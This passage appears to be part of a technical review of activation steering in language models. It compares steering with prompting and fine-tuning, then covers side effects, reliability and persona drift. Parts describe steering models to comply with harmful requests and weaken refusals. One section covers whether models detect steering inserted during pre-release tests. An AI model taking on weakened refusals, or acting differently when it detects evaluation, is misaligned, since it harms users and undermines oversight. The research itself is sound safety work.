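The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but is nearly useless for steering. Wu and colleagues also chose SAE features by how well the features detected the concept in the training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

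Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while LoReFT's rose only from 0.71 to 0.77. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but larger models are generally better at following instructions, which would widen the gap.

### A defence of sparse autoencoders

SAEs may have done poorly partly because their features were poorly labelled. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so a feature may have failed to produce its labelled concept because the label was wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) addressed this problem and reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

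They replaced both the labels and the way of choosing features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts. They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post and looked for a tag that matched this pattern. A feature for baseball, for instance, should be active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few tokens elsewhere. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in which the tag had at least 50 posts and the feature's estimated effect on the model's output met a minimum.

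With these features, steering Gemma-2-9B did about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6. Steering remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the strength separately for each feature, which they describe as a departure from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues write that they did the same in AxBench, so this is unlikely to explain the improvement.

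The comparison with LoRA is indirect. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts, which were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels. In addition, the selection keeps only concepts that match an SAE feature well, while an engineer usually starts with a concept that may have no matching feature.

SAE steering itself still improved. On the concept rating alone, it nearly matched prompting when it used the new labels, but not when it used the old ones. If the concepts had merely become easier for the judge to recognise, both methods should have gained and the gap should have stayed. Jørgensen and Hansen found that dropping the requirement about the feature's effect on the output made little difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from accurate labels. They still regard SAE steering as a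 research tool, and call it "controlled damage" to the model.

They also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that plainly matched the target topic. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did. There was no clear sign that the judge favours one method, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

### Imitating a prompt

If prompting works better than steering, one can try to make steering copy a prompt's effect on the activations. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* starts with an answer that the model wrote under an instruction, such as to flatter the user. It runs the model on that answer with and without the instruction and takes the difference between the activations. The differences are large at some tokens and close to zero at others. For flattery, they are largest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer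 could turn either flattering or neutral.

Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) therefore computes a separate strength for each token from its activation h:

h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

Here z is the steering direction, α is an overall strength, and w, b and z are learned during training. If w·h + b is 1.5 for one token and −0.4 for the next, PSR adds 1.5αz to the first and leaves the second unchanged. Like the cap, this formula changes slope at a threshold, so it can't be folded into the existing weights.

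PSR can be trained either to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes in the edited layer and later ones, or to make the prompted answer likely. For tests of personality traits and formatting, the researchers trained it on the model's own prompted answers, after discarding most of those in which the prompt failed. PSR can therefore, in principle, become more reliable than the prompt it copies. For AxBench, they used the 72 ready-made answers per concept.

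The table shows AxBench scores at layer 20 for edits trained to reproduce activations. It separates the effect of varying the strength from the effect of editing every layer.

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same strength at every token, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Same strength at every token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
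| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

PSR at all layers beats prompting on both models. Most of the gain comes from steering at all layers instead of one, and varying the strengths adds 0.09 or less. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fixed vectors at every layer come within 0.03 of prompting. This may be because later layers can redistribute a uniform change across tokens. When the same vector was added to every token at layer 16 of a Llama model, the changes at layer 26 were starting to resemble the uneven pattern that a prompt produces.

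PSR's lead on Gemma-2-2B also involves a tradeoff. PSR put the concept into more answers than prompting did, with an average concept rating of 1.06 compared with 0.72, but its answers were less responsive to the request, with a rating of 1.43 compared with 1.76.

IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions such as "do not use commas". A short program can check the answers, so no judge is needed. With all layers edited and training aimed at the answer, PSR followed 69 per cent of instructions on Phi-3-mini, against 73 per cent for prompting, and 72 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, against 86 per cent. The two methods nearly tied on the other two models. Some instructions contain a number, as in "write three sections", and one direction per instruction type cannot represent that number. Excluding those instructions, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

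Combining prompting with single-layer PSR gave the best results. Mistral 7B followed 62 per cent of the formatting instructions with prompting alone and 86 per cent when PSR was added. On Gemma-2-9B, adding PSR raised compliance from 86 to 93 per cent. The text became less coherent on Mistral (from 81.5 to 75.5 on a 100-point scale) and stayed about the same on Gemma-2-9B.

### One module for many concepts

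PSR needs a new training run for every concept. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, avoid this with FLAS (Flow-based Activation Steering), a single module that takes a written description of the concept as an input. It moves the activation in N small steps, each of which replaces h with

h + (T/N) v(h, t, c)

where c is the description, t is the progress so far, T is the total strength and v is the output of the module. If v were always the same vector δ, the steps would add up to Tδ, which is ordinary steering. In FLAS, v depends on where the activation has already moved, so the path can bend. It also depends on the token's position and on earlier tokens. The module resembles one extra transformer layer with an additional attention step that draws on the concept description.

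Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on all but 500 of the roughly 16,000 concepts in AxBench's larger dataset. They tested it on 100 of those 500, using three steps and a strength of T = 2 for every concept. FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. HyperSteer, an earlier network that generates a steering vector from a description, had scored 0.608 and 0.934.

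FLAS has a large lead over prompting on Gemma-2-2B, but its lead on Gemma-2-9B is only 0.022. Jin and colleagues calculated that, on the smaller model, the choice of 100 concepts can shift a score by almost 0.04. They also took prompting's scores from earlier papers, and because the AxBench team had not published its list of held-out concepts, FLAS and prompting were tested on different ones. It is safest to call the result on the larger model a tie. FLAS had one disadvantage against older steering methods, which could use a different strength for each concept.

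On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS overtook prompting only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and it was still improving at 16,000. It scored 0.837 with one step instead of three, and 1.020 with ten. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved paths that differ from token to token. These scores support using several steps, but even the one-step version beat prompting on this model. PSR also reached 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B with one fixed direction per layer, although editing every layer is itself a series of steps.

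None of the benchmark's three ratings measures whether an answer is true. In one example, the target concept was numerical references, and the user asked why stars are hard to see in a city. FLAS's answer included "181,000 artificial lights" and "$1,200 in damages", figures that look invented, and it scored 1.2 on the judge's ratings. The prompted answer explained light pollution without such figures and scored 0.

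### Costs

The methods spread their costs differently. The table is for Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Work for each new concept | Trained numbers | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction | 0 | Very little, from a longer prompt |
| Difference between averages | Run the model on contrasting texts | 0 | About none |
| PSR, all layers | Train on 72 answers | About 120,000 per concept | One dot product and one vector addition per layer |
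| FLAS | Process a short description | 97.6 million, once | 52% |

Training FLAS takes a lot of compute. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 training steps of 32 examples each on data-centre GPUs, and each base model needs its own module. On Gemma-2-9B, the module has 255 million weights and slows generation by 39 per cent and the initial processing of the prompt by about 60 per cent. Jin and colleagues expect better software to reduce the slowdown in generation to about 20 per cent. PSR adds very little arithmetic, but someone has to train and store a separate edit for each concept. ReFT-r1 also needs a separate edit for each concept, and training each one takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations.

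The SAE approach also requires trained SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen could label features for most forums in under 24 hours on one machine with H100 GPUs, but only because Google had already trained the SAEs they used.

### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

AxBench tests whether a model can work a concept into its answers. Most fine-tuning instead aims to make the model better at a task. Adila and colleagues compared activation edits with fine-tuning on six such tasks, including yes-or-no questions, school mathematics and long nested lists of operations. Their edit replaces the activation h with h + W₂W₁h after every layer, where W₁ reduces h to eight numbers and W₂ expands these back to the original size. For the smallest Llama model, this requires training about half a million parameters, or 0.04 per cent of the model's total.

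Across these six tasks and four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the activation edit came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. Edits from the ReFT family with the same number of trained values fell short by 2.8 to 10.9 points. LoRA, with about ten times as many trained values, fell short by 2.2 and 1.7 points on the two smallest models. But LoRA did better on Qwen3 4B, where it beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points and the activation edit fell 0.9 points short.

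Adila and colleagues also trained the simplest version, one fixed vector per layer, which fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average. Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to changing a bias, so training a few thousand biases per layer achieves most of what full fine-tuning does on these tasks.

The edits also worked with other kinds of training. After instruction tuning on about 52,000 examples, the version with an added nonlinear step won 11.3 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 11.5 per cent for full fine-tuning and 10.5 per cent for LoRA. The standard errors are about 0.5 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 84.7 per cent with the activation edit and 81.5 per cent with LoRA.

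Training LoRA and an activation edit together helped less. A fair comparison is with a larger LoRA, because the joint method trains almost as many parameters. The joint method scored higher in five of nine combinations of model and task, tied in one and scored lower in three. Its gains were all 0.6 points or less, while its largest loss was 5 points, on a commonsense test with the small Llama model.

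### Computed vectors and trained edits

When researchers report that steering matches fine-tuning, they usually mean steering with trained edits to activations. Like LoRA, these edits require examples of good answers and gradient descent through the whole model, but they save storage and, to a lesser extent, memory during training. The early steering papers popularized using a difference between average activations, which takes less compute because it needs only forward passes.

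The personality tests in *Steer Like the LLM* show how much training contributes when the form of the edit stays the same. The paper steers Llama-3.1-8B towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, adjusting the strength until the text is as coherent as prompted text. When the strength of the trait was rated from 0 to 100, a computed vector at one layer scored 30.2 and a trained vector at the same layer scored 51.1. PSR at every layer scored 96.4, and prompting scored 95.7. The gap between the two single vectors was similar on Qwen2.5-7B (34.8 and 50.5) and larger on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (28.9 and 55.2).

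A more elaborate formula does not make up for the lack of such training. Jin and colleagues tested Linear-AcT, which scales and shifts activations, on AxBench. At layer 20 it scored 0.144 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.270 on Gemma-2-9B, slightly below the plain difference between averages.

### Effects on individual inputs

Averages can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such inputs in 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and opinions, using Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the alternative, and measured the slope of this difference as they increased the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope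 means that the vector pushes the model away from the target answer.

In several of the question sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A vector can still seem successful if only the average slope is reported. For example, if 60 per cent of questions have a slope of 2 and 40 per cent have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels, A and B. Tan and colleagues randomised the labels when they built each vector, yet the vector for corrigibility worked better when the target answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. The labels explained much of the variation in some question sets but left most of it unexplained in others. These results come from multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how often steering backfires in conversation.

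Tan and colleagues also built vectors with one prompt and used them with another that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were mostly easy to steer under the new one too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because engineers usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

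Trained edits give uneven results as well. With FLAS on Gemma-2-2B, scores for different requests about the same concept typically had a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.24 for the average scores of different concepts. Some of the variation between requests comes from random sampling and the coarse scoring scale, but a good average for a concept doesn't guarantee a good answer to every request.

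*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from June 2025 that appeared online in February 2026, looks for signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build a vector. It covers 36 of these question sets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was generally more reliable on question sets whose training pairs agreed more closely on a direction. For example, suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but their similarity with it is only 0.45. Both sets produce the same steering vector, so you have to look at the pairs to see that it summarizes the second set poorly.

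The other sign is clear separation between the two groups of activations along the steering vector. Behaviours with better separation were easier to steer reliably. If the groups' averages are 2 apart, they hardly overlap when each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but mostly overlap when it is 4.

The thesis attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction describes poorly. The two measures fit this explanation, but low agreement could also come from noisy examples, or from a question set that mixes several behaviours, as Tan and colleagues suggest. Rewording the prompts used to build the vectors did not make steering reliable. The seven kinds of prompt tested gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

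Both measures require little extra computation, because they use activations that an engineer has to record anyway, and they can show before any steering that a behaviour is a bad candidate for it. But they describe a whole set of training examples, so they cannot identify which prompts will cause the vector to have the opposite of its intended effect.

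## Side effects and attempts to limit them

Even when steering has the intended effect, it usually has other effects too. AxBench's fluency rating detects incoherent text, but a steered model can write fluently while making more arithmetic mistakes, flattering its users or refusing fewer harmful requests. Researchers look for such side effects by running the same tests with and without steering, including tests of abilities and behaviours that steering is not meant to change.

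### Effects on 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness, initiative and admitting uncertainty. For each one, they computed a steering vector as a difference between average activations, and kept it if it reliably changed its own behaviour. This left 52 vectors for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. They applied each vector at five strengths, all within the range where the text stayed coherent, and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. Another language model then rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

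For each pair of behaviours, a straight line fitted to the ratings shows how the second behaviour changes as steering towards the first gets stronger. If the average rating for thoroughness falls from 3.0 to 2.8 between the lowest and highest strength, the effect is −0.2. These effects form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each rated one.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for a typical vector. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the strongest tenth exceeded 0.76 points in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The number of side effects varied a lot between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

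Many of these side effects reflect a single pattern, in which steering makes answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. This pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. Answer length explains at most 19 per cent of the effects, so the pattern involves more than length. Roughly half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues remove the pattern.

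Steering behaviour A often affects behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where both effects were significant, the effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

This is a problem for a common safety check, which compares a new steering vector with the vectors for behaviours the engineer wants to protect. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is applied, so it cannot predict both effects when they have opposite signs. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23 per cent. Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal either, so a vector that points well away from that direction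 may still be unsafe.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. Let v_A be the steering vector for behaviour A, and let r_B be a linear probe that reads behaviour B from the activations a few layers later. The forecast effect of A on B is

r_B · (W v_A)

where W is a matrix that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The researchers fit the probes and W to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring a full matrix takes about 128,000 steered ones.

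For example, ignoring W, let v_A = (1, 0), r_A = (1, −0.5), v_B = (0, 1) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. Because v_A and v_B have a cosine similarity of zero, one would expect no effect in either direction from that measure alone.

For the tenth of side effects that it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at ranking the effects by size and sign. Its forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Two halves of the measured data correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so most of the gap is due to errors in the forecasts rather than noise in the measurements. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes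 could read well.

The behaviours that tend to change under other vectors were a better guide to the largest side effects than the forecast was, but identifying them requires steering experiments. The forecast is therefore most useful for deciding what to test first. All the ratings also come from a language model judge. A second judge mostly agreed with it, but human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours they checked.

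### Safety and general ability

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tests for side effects using 17 existing datasets, grouped into seven perspectives: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgement. It applies five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with three aims: making the model comply with harmful requests, reducing hallucination and reducing bias.

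Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change on the datasets outside the target perspective. If three scores change by 0, 3 and −6 points, entanglement is √((0 + 9 + 36)/3), or about 3.9. Squaring makes improvements count as much as losses, so one has to look at the separate scores to see whether the changes are harmful.

Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever target the researchers chose. Entanglement there exceeded 10 per cent in Llama and was around 5 per cent in the other two models. The worst single loss, on a social behaviour, was 76 per cent. Some trade-offs were hard to anticipate:

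- Models steered to comply with harmful requests also became more sycophantic, but only some of them became more biased or worse at moral questions.
- Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.
- In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could increase another.

Reasoning seemed safe, with entanglement below 2 per cent. But this probably depends on Siu and colleagues' default check, which rejects directions that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, steering was at least as effective against harmfulness and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

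Other researchers found large losses of ability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models with SAE features and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When steered to be concise or diplomatic, the 8-billion-weight model scored 60.8 per cent, within 5 to 10 points of the unsteered model. Emotional and creative styles caused far larger losses. The paper compares these results with simple prompting and attributes most of the loss to the way steering changes activations, not to the styles themselves.

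Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to inputs that seem to need it. For harmfulness, it was as effective as steering without the check, and entanglement stayed close to the level with the check. It worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the condition. When the researchers used it to stop Llama from contradicting the text it was given, the model still became more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

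### Steering and attention

A steered model may become less capable because the steering vector draws attention away from the tokens the model needs. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this by adding λr to the queries in attention heads, where r is a vector and λ is the steering strength. This changes the score of a token with key k by λr·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in the key. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect, so the vector changes attention only if r·k differs between tokens.

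In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80 per cent of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. In one example, a model steered towards seeking power wrongly said that a word problem about pizza did not state the price.

Removing every part of the steering vector r that changes attention also removes most of the steering. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, removes only the parts that move attention between focus tokens and other tokens. For each attention head, it finds the main directions in which the keys of the two groups differ and projects them out of r.

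For example, suppose the focus tokens have keys (4, 0) and (4, 1), and two other tokens have keys (0, 0) and (0, 1). The groups differ mainly in the first entry. Adding r = (−1, 1) to the query changes the focus tokens' scores by −4 and −3 and the others' by 0 and 1, ignoring λ and √d. Projection removes the first entry of r, leaving (0, 1), so the scores change by 0 and 1 in both groups. The vector can still move attention within each group, but it no longer moves attention away from the focus tokens as a whole.

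SKOP makes this correction in the 20 per cent of heads most at risk and leaves the vector unchanged in the rest. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with corrigibility on a scale from 1 to 4 and the other columns in percentages.

| Method | Corrigibility | Truthful and informative answers | Science questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
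| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| LoRA | 2.68 | 55.4 | 38.5 | 29.0 |

(The last two columns are averages over all the steering targets.)

SKOP kept nearly all the effect of query steering while avoiding most of the damage. Without SKOP, the damage was so large partly because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best, without limiting the loss of other abilities. An engineer who set such a limit would use weaker steering.

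SKOP also helped with long texts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens while following a formatting instruction, it found the fact 97.8 per cent of the time without steering, 72.6 per cent with query steering and 88.2 per cent with SKOP. These tests support the attention-based explanation of the damage caused by editing queries. A vector added to the residual stream also changes keys, values and MLP inputs, so attention may account for less of the damage there. SKOP does not yet cover residual-stream steering.

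The LoRA results show that weight edits can have equally serious side effects. LoRA did less damage than Contrastive Activation Addition, but it also had less effect on truthfulness, and SKOP did better than LoRA in every column. The comparison may be a little unfair to LoRA, because SKOP uses sample questions from benchmarks of general ability to decide what to remove. A developer could mix similar questions into LoRA's training data, but Luo and colleagues do not appear to have done so.

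### Steering fewer tokens

Engineers usually add the steering vector at every token, even where the text already shows the desired behaviour, and the damage may build up over a long answer.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all these additions are necessary by steering each token with probability p. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, steering 70 per cent of the tokens kept more than 75 per cent of the effect, which is not much better than proportional. In Gemma-2-2B, repetition and perplexity rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. However, the best steering strength was higher when fewer tokens were steered, which may offset some of the benefit.

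If some tokens need steering more than others, choosing them should work better than tossing a coin. In *Right Token, Right Time*, largely the same group compares two ways of choosing. The first, CFP, measures how far each activation already extends in the desired direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. The second, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short of a target. It steers the next token with probability

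p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

where e is the current shortfall, ē is the running average, and the other numbers are settings. Suppose p₀ = 0.4, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.2, and the current token falls short by 1. If the text was on target until now and the new token counts for a tenth of the average, ē is 0.1 and the probability is 0.52. If every recent token has fallen short by 1, the probability is 0.7. Unlike PID steering, CLABS therefore responds to the text that the model is writing.

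The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary requests. A language model compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. A win rate above 50 per cent means the judging model chose the steered answer more often than not.

| Tokens steered | Win rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 |
| All | 43.2 | 41.2 |
| A random half | 50.1 | 30.2 |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 57.1 | 24.5 |
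| Half, chosen by CLABS | 56.2 | 23.9 |

The choice of tokens matters, since the methods in the last three rows steer the same number of tokens at the same strength but get different results. CFP and CLABS also changed behaviour more than random selection did, and two to three times as much when they steered only a small share of tokens. When it steered about half the tokens, CLABS kept 89 to 92 per cent of the full effect on emotions.

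There is less evidence that keeping track of the whole answer helps. CLABS had an advantage over CFP mainly when it could steer only a few tokens, and the two are about equal in the table. The results also don't establish that damage accumulates, because steering fewer tokens would reduce the total damage even if each edit affected only its own token.

### Steering only the start

*One Token Can Be Enough* goes further and edits activations only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. It tests this prefix steering on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights and five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem.

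On OLMo 3 7B, steering only the first few tokens of the answer kept most of the safety effect of steering all of it, and the model scored higher on a general knowledge test. The same pattern mostly held for the other models and tasks, although steering the whole answer gave the strongest control in some cases. Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one, but generally preserved less of the model's ability.

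Part of the advantage could come from the choice of strengths. For ordinary vector addition, the researchers tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. In the main comparison of durations, they picked the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's test score. The best strength for steering a whole answer could easily lie between two of these values. But short prefixes also compared well with methods that gradually reduce the strength or adapt it to the text.

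Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, while steering did better on safety and on giving the answer in plain text. The researchers suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, and that steering is more useful when an instruction goes against such a tendency.

Eshraghi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because their version of early steering, which edits a window of 32 or 64 tokens, did worse than steering random tokens. However, they applied early steering to only a random share of the texts. At a setting of 50 per cent, half the texts received no steering, so the weaker average is little evidence of how well early steering works when it is used.

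### Editing fewer entries

Another way to make an edit smaller is to change fewer of the numbers in each activation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula y = Wx. The output y is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by one entry of x, so changing a single entry changes how much one column contributes to the output. Some columns favour useful words, and others favour irrelevant or harmful ones.

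They demonstrated this with yes-or-no questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. The model answered 70.52 per cent correctly without steering and 73.70 per cent when they steered all 128 entries of one attention head's output. Steering a single entry gave 74.53 per cent, while steering some others lowered accuracy. That entry was the best of about 32 they tried, so its small advantage over steering all 128 may be due to chance, but the variation between entries supports their argument.

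AUSteer counts how often an activation entry is higher for the good answer in pairs of good and bad answers. If this happens in 80 per cent of pairs, AUSteer multiplies the entry by 1 + 0.8α, where α is the overall strength. If the entry is usually lower for good answers, AUSteer shrinks it instead. It edits at most 100 entries across the model.

On five tests of common sense and mathematics, the version of AUSteer that edits MLPs raised the average accuracy of Llama 2 from 56.0 to 61.3 per cent. Contrastive Activation Addition, which changes 4,096 entries, reached 58.5 per cent. For Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy was 78.2 per cent without steering, 84.0 with AUSteer and 81.1 with Contrastive Activation Addition.

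These results show that a small edit can be effective, but they are weak evidence about side effects. Feng and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the tasks they were steering for. Their closest test for side effects had three people rate the text's fluency and diversity on a five-point scale, and AUSteer scored only 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than the main comparison method. The accuracy gain may also come partly from scaling each entry in proportion to its current value, because average accuracy in Gemma fell by 1.9 points when they used a fixed shift instead.

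### Steering during training

Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) offers a way to combine an activation edit with a change to the weights. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can produce one automatically from a description of the trait. An engineer can subtract the vector while the model generates text, as in ordinary steering. In preventative steering, the engineer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

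Adding a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning can prevent the model from becoming sycophantic. Suppose that fitting the training data requires activations to move 3 units further in the sycophantic direction. Fine-tuning would normally change the weights to produce those 3 units. If the software adds them during training, the weights don't have to change in that way. The finished model then runs without the vector.

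Two of the researchers behind persona vectors recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for two Qwen models and one Llama model. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3, and the text stayed coherent. But the method only partly suppressed the traits. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers had raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent. With the strongest steering, sycophancy still scored 28 to 76 per cent and hallucination 70 to 95 per cent.

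Subtracting the vector during answers brought the traits below 6 per cent. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent except for hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40 per cent. Tang and colleagues applied this method to the original models, whose trait scores were already only 4 to 34 per cent, and not to the fine-tuned ones, so the low scores don't show that steering during answers suppresses traits better. They also didn't measure MMLU for it, so their results don't show which method preserves more ability.

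Other behavior changed even when the MMLU score stayed stable. Preventative steering against hallucination reduced compliance with harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points on one safety test, a much larger change than in hallucination itself. The steering may mostly have restored refusals, because fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened them. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and in every model at least one safety test improved while another got worse.

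### Acting only beyond a threshold

*The Assistant Axis* applies a floor, which changes only activations below a minimum, to conversations where the model drifts from its usual persona. Drift was common when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, but coding and practical questions kept the persona stable.

The paper tested the edit on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt meant to draw the model into another persona. The edit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A few settings slightly improved some of these scores. The best settings edited layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

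These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the settings. The edit may also affect about half of the assistant's ordinary answers, because the minimum it enforces is close to the assistant's average. The model's abilities held up anyway, which suggests that moving an activation back towards a value normal for the assistant does little harm.

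Normal activation values depend on the language, however. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set on English text did not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If ordinary answers in another language have activations below the English minimum, the edit will change them even when the model has not drifted.

### Detection and recovery

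Developers also steer models in pre-release tests, so it matters whether a model can detect the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that someone might insert a "thought" into their activations. The models sometimes reported the insertion and named the concept before their own text could have revealed it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in open models, but only after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised the detection rate in a Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by adding a document to the prompt which argued that AI introspection is possible. In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025), the best model fine-tuned to detect insertions caught 95.5 per cent of them,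 but the models trained this way also became easier to steer.

Steered models rarely correct themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered practical questions. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8 per cent of cases, and four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained such a restart. The restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the off-topic text, because an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself even more often. But after a restart, the steered model stayed on topic better than the preceding text alone could explain.

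## Use on large models and what it requires

Researchers outside the big AI companies mostly steer open models, because they can download the weights and run them with their own code. Companies can also steer their own closed models, and most public information about this comes from Anthropic. It has steered its models mainly in internal tests, and has only briefly let the public use a steered model.

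### Golden Gate Claude

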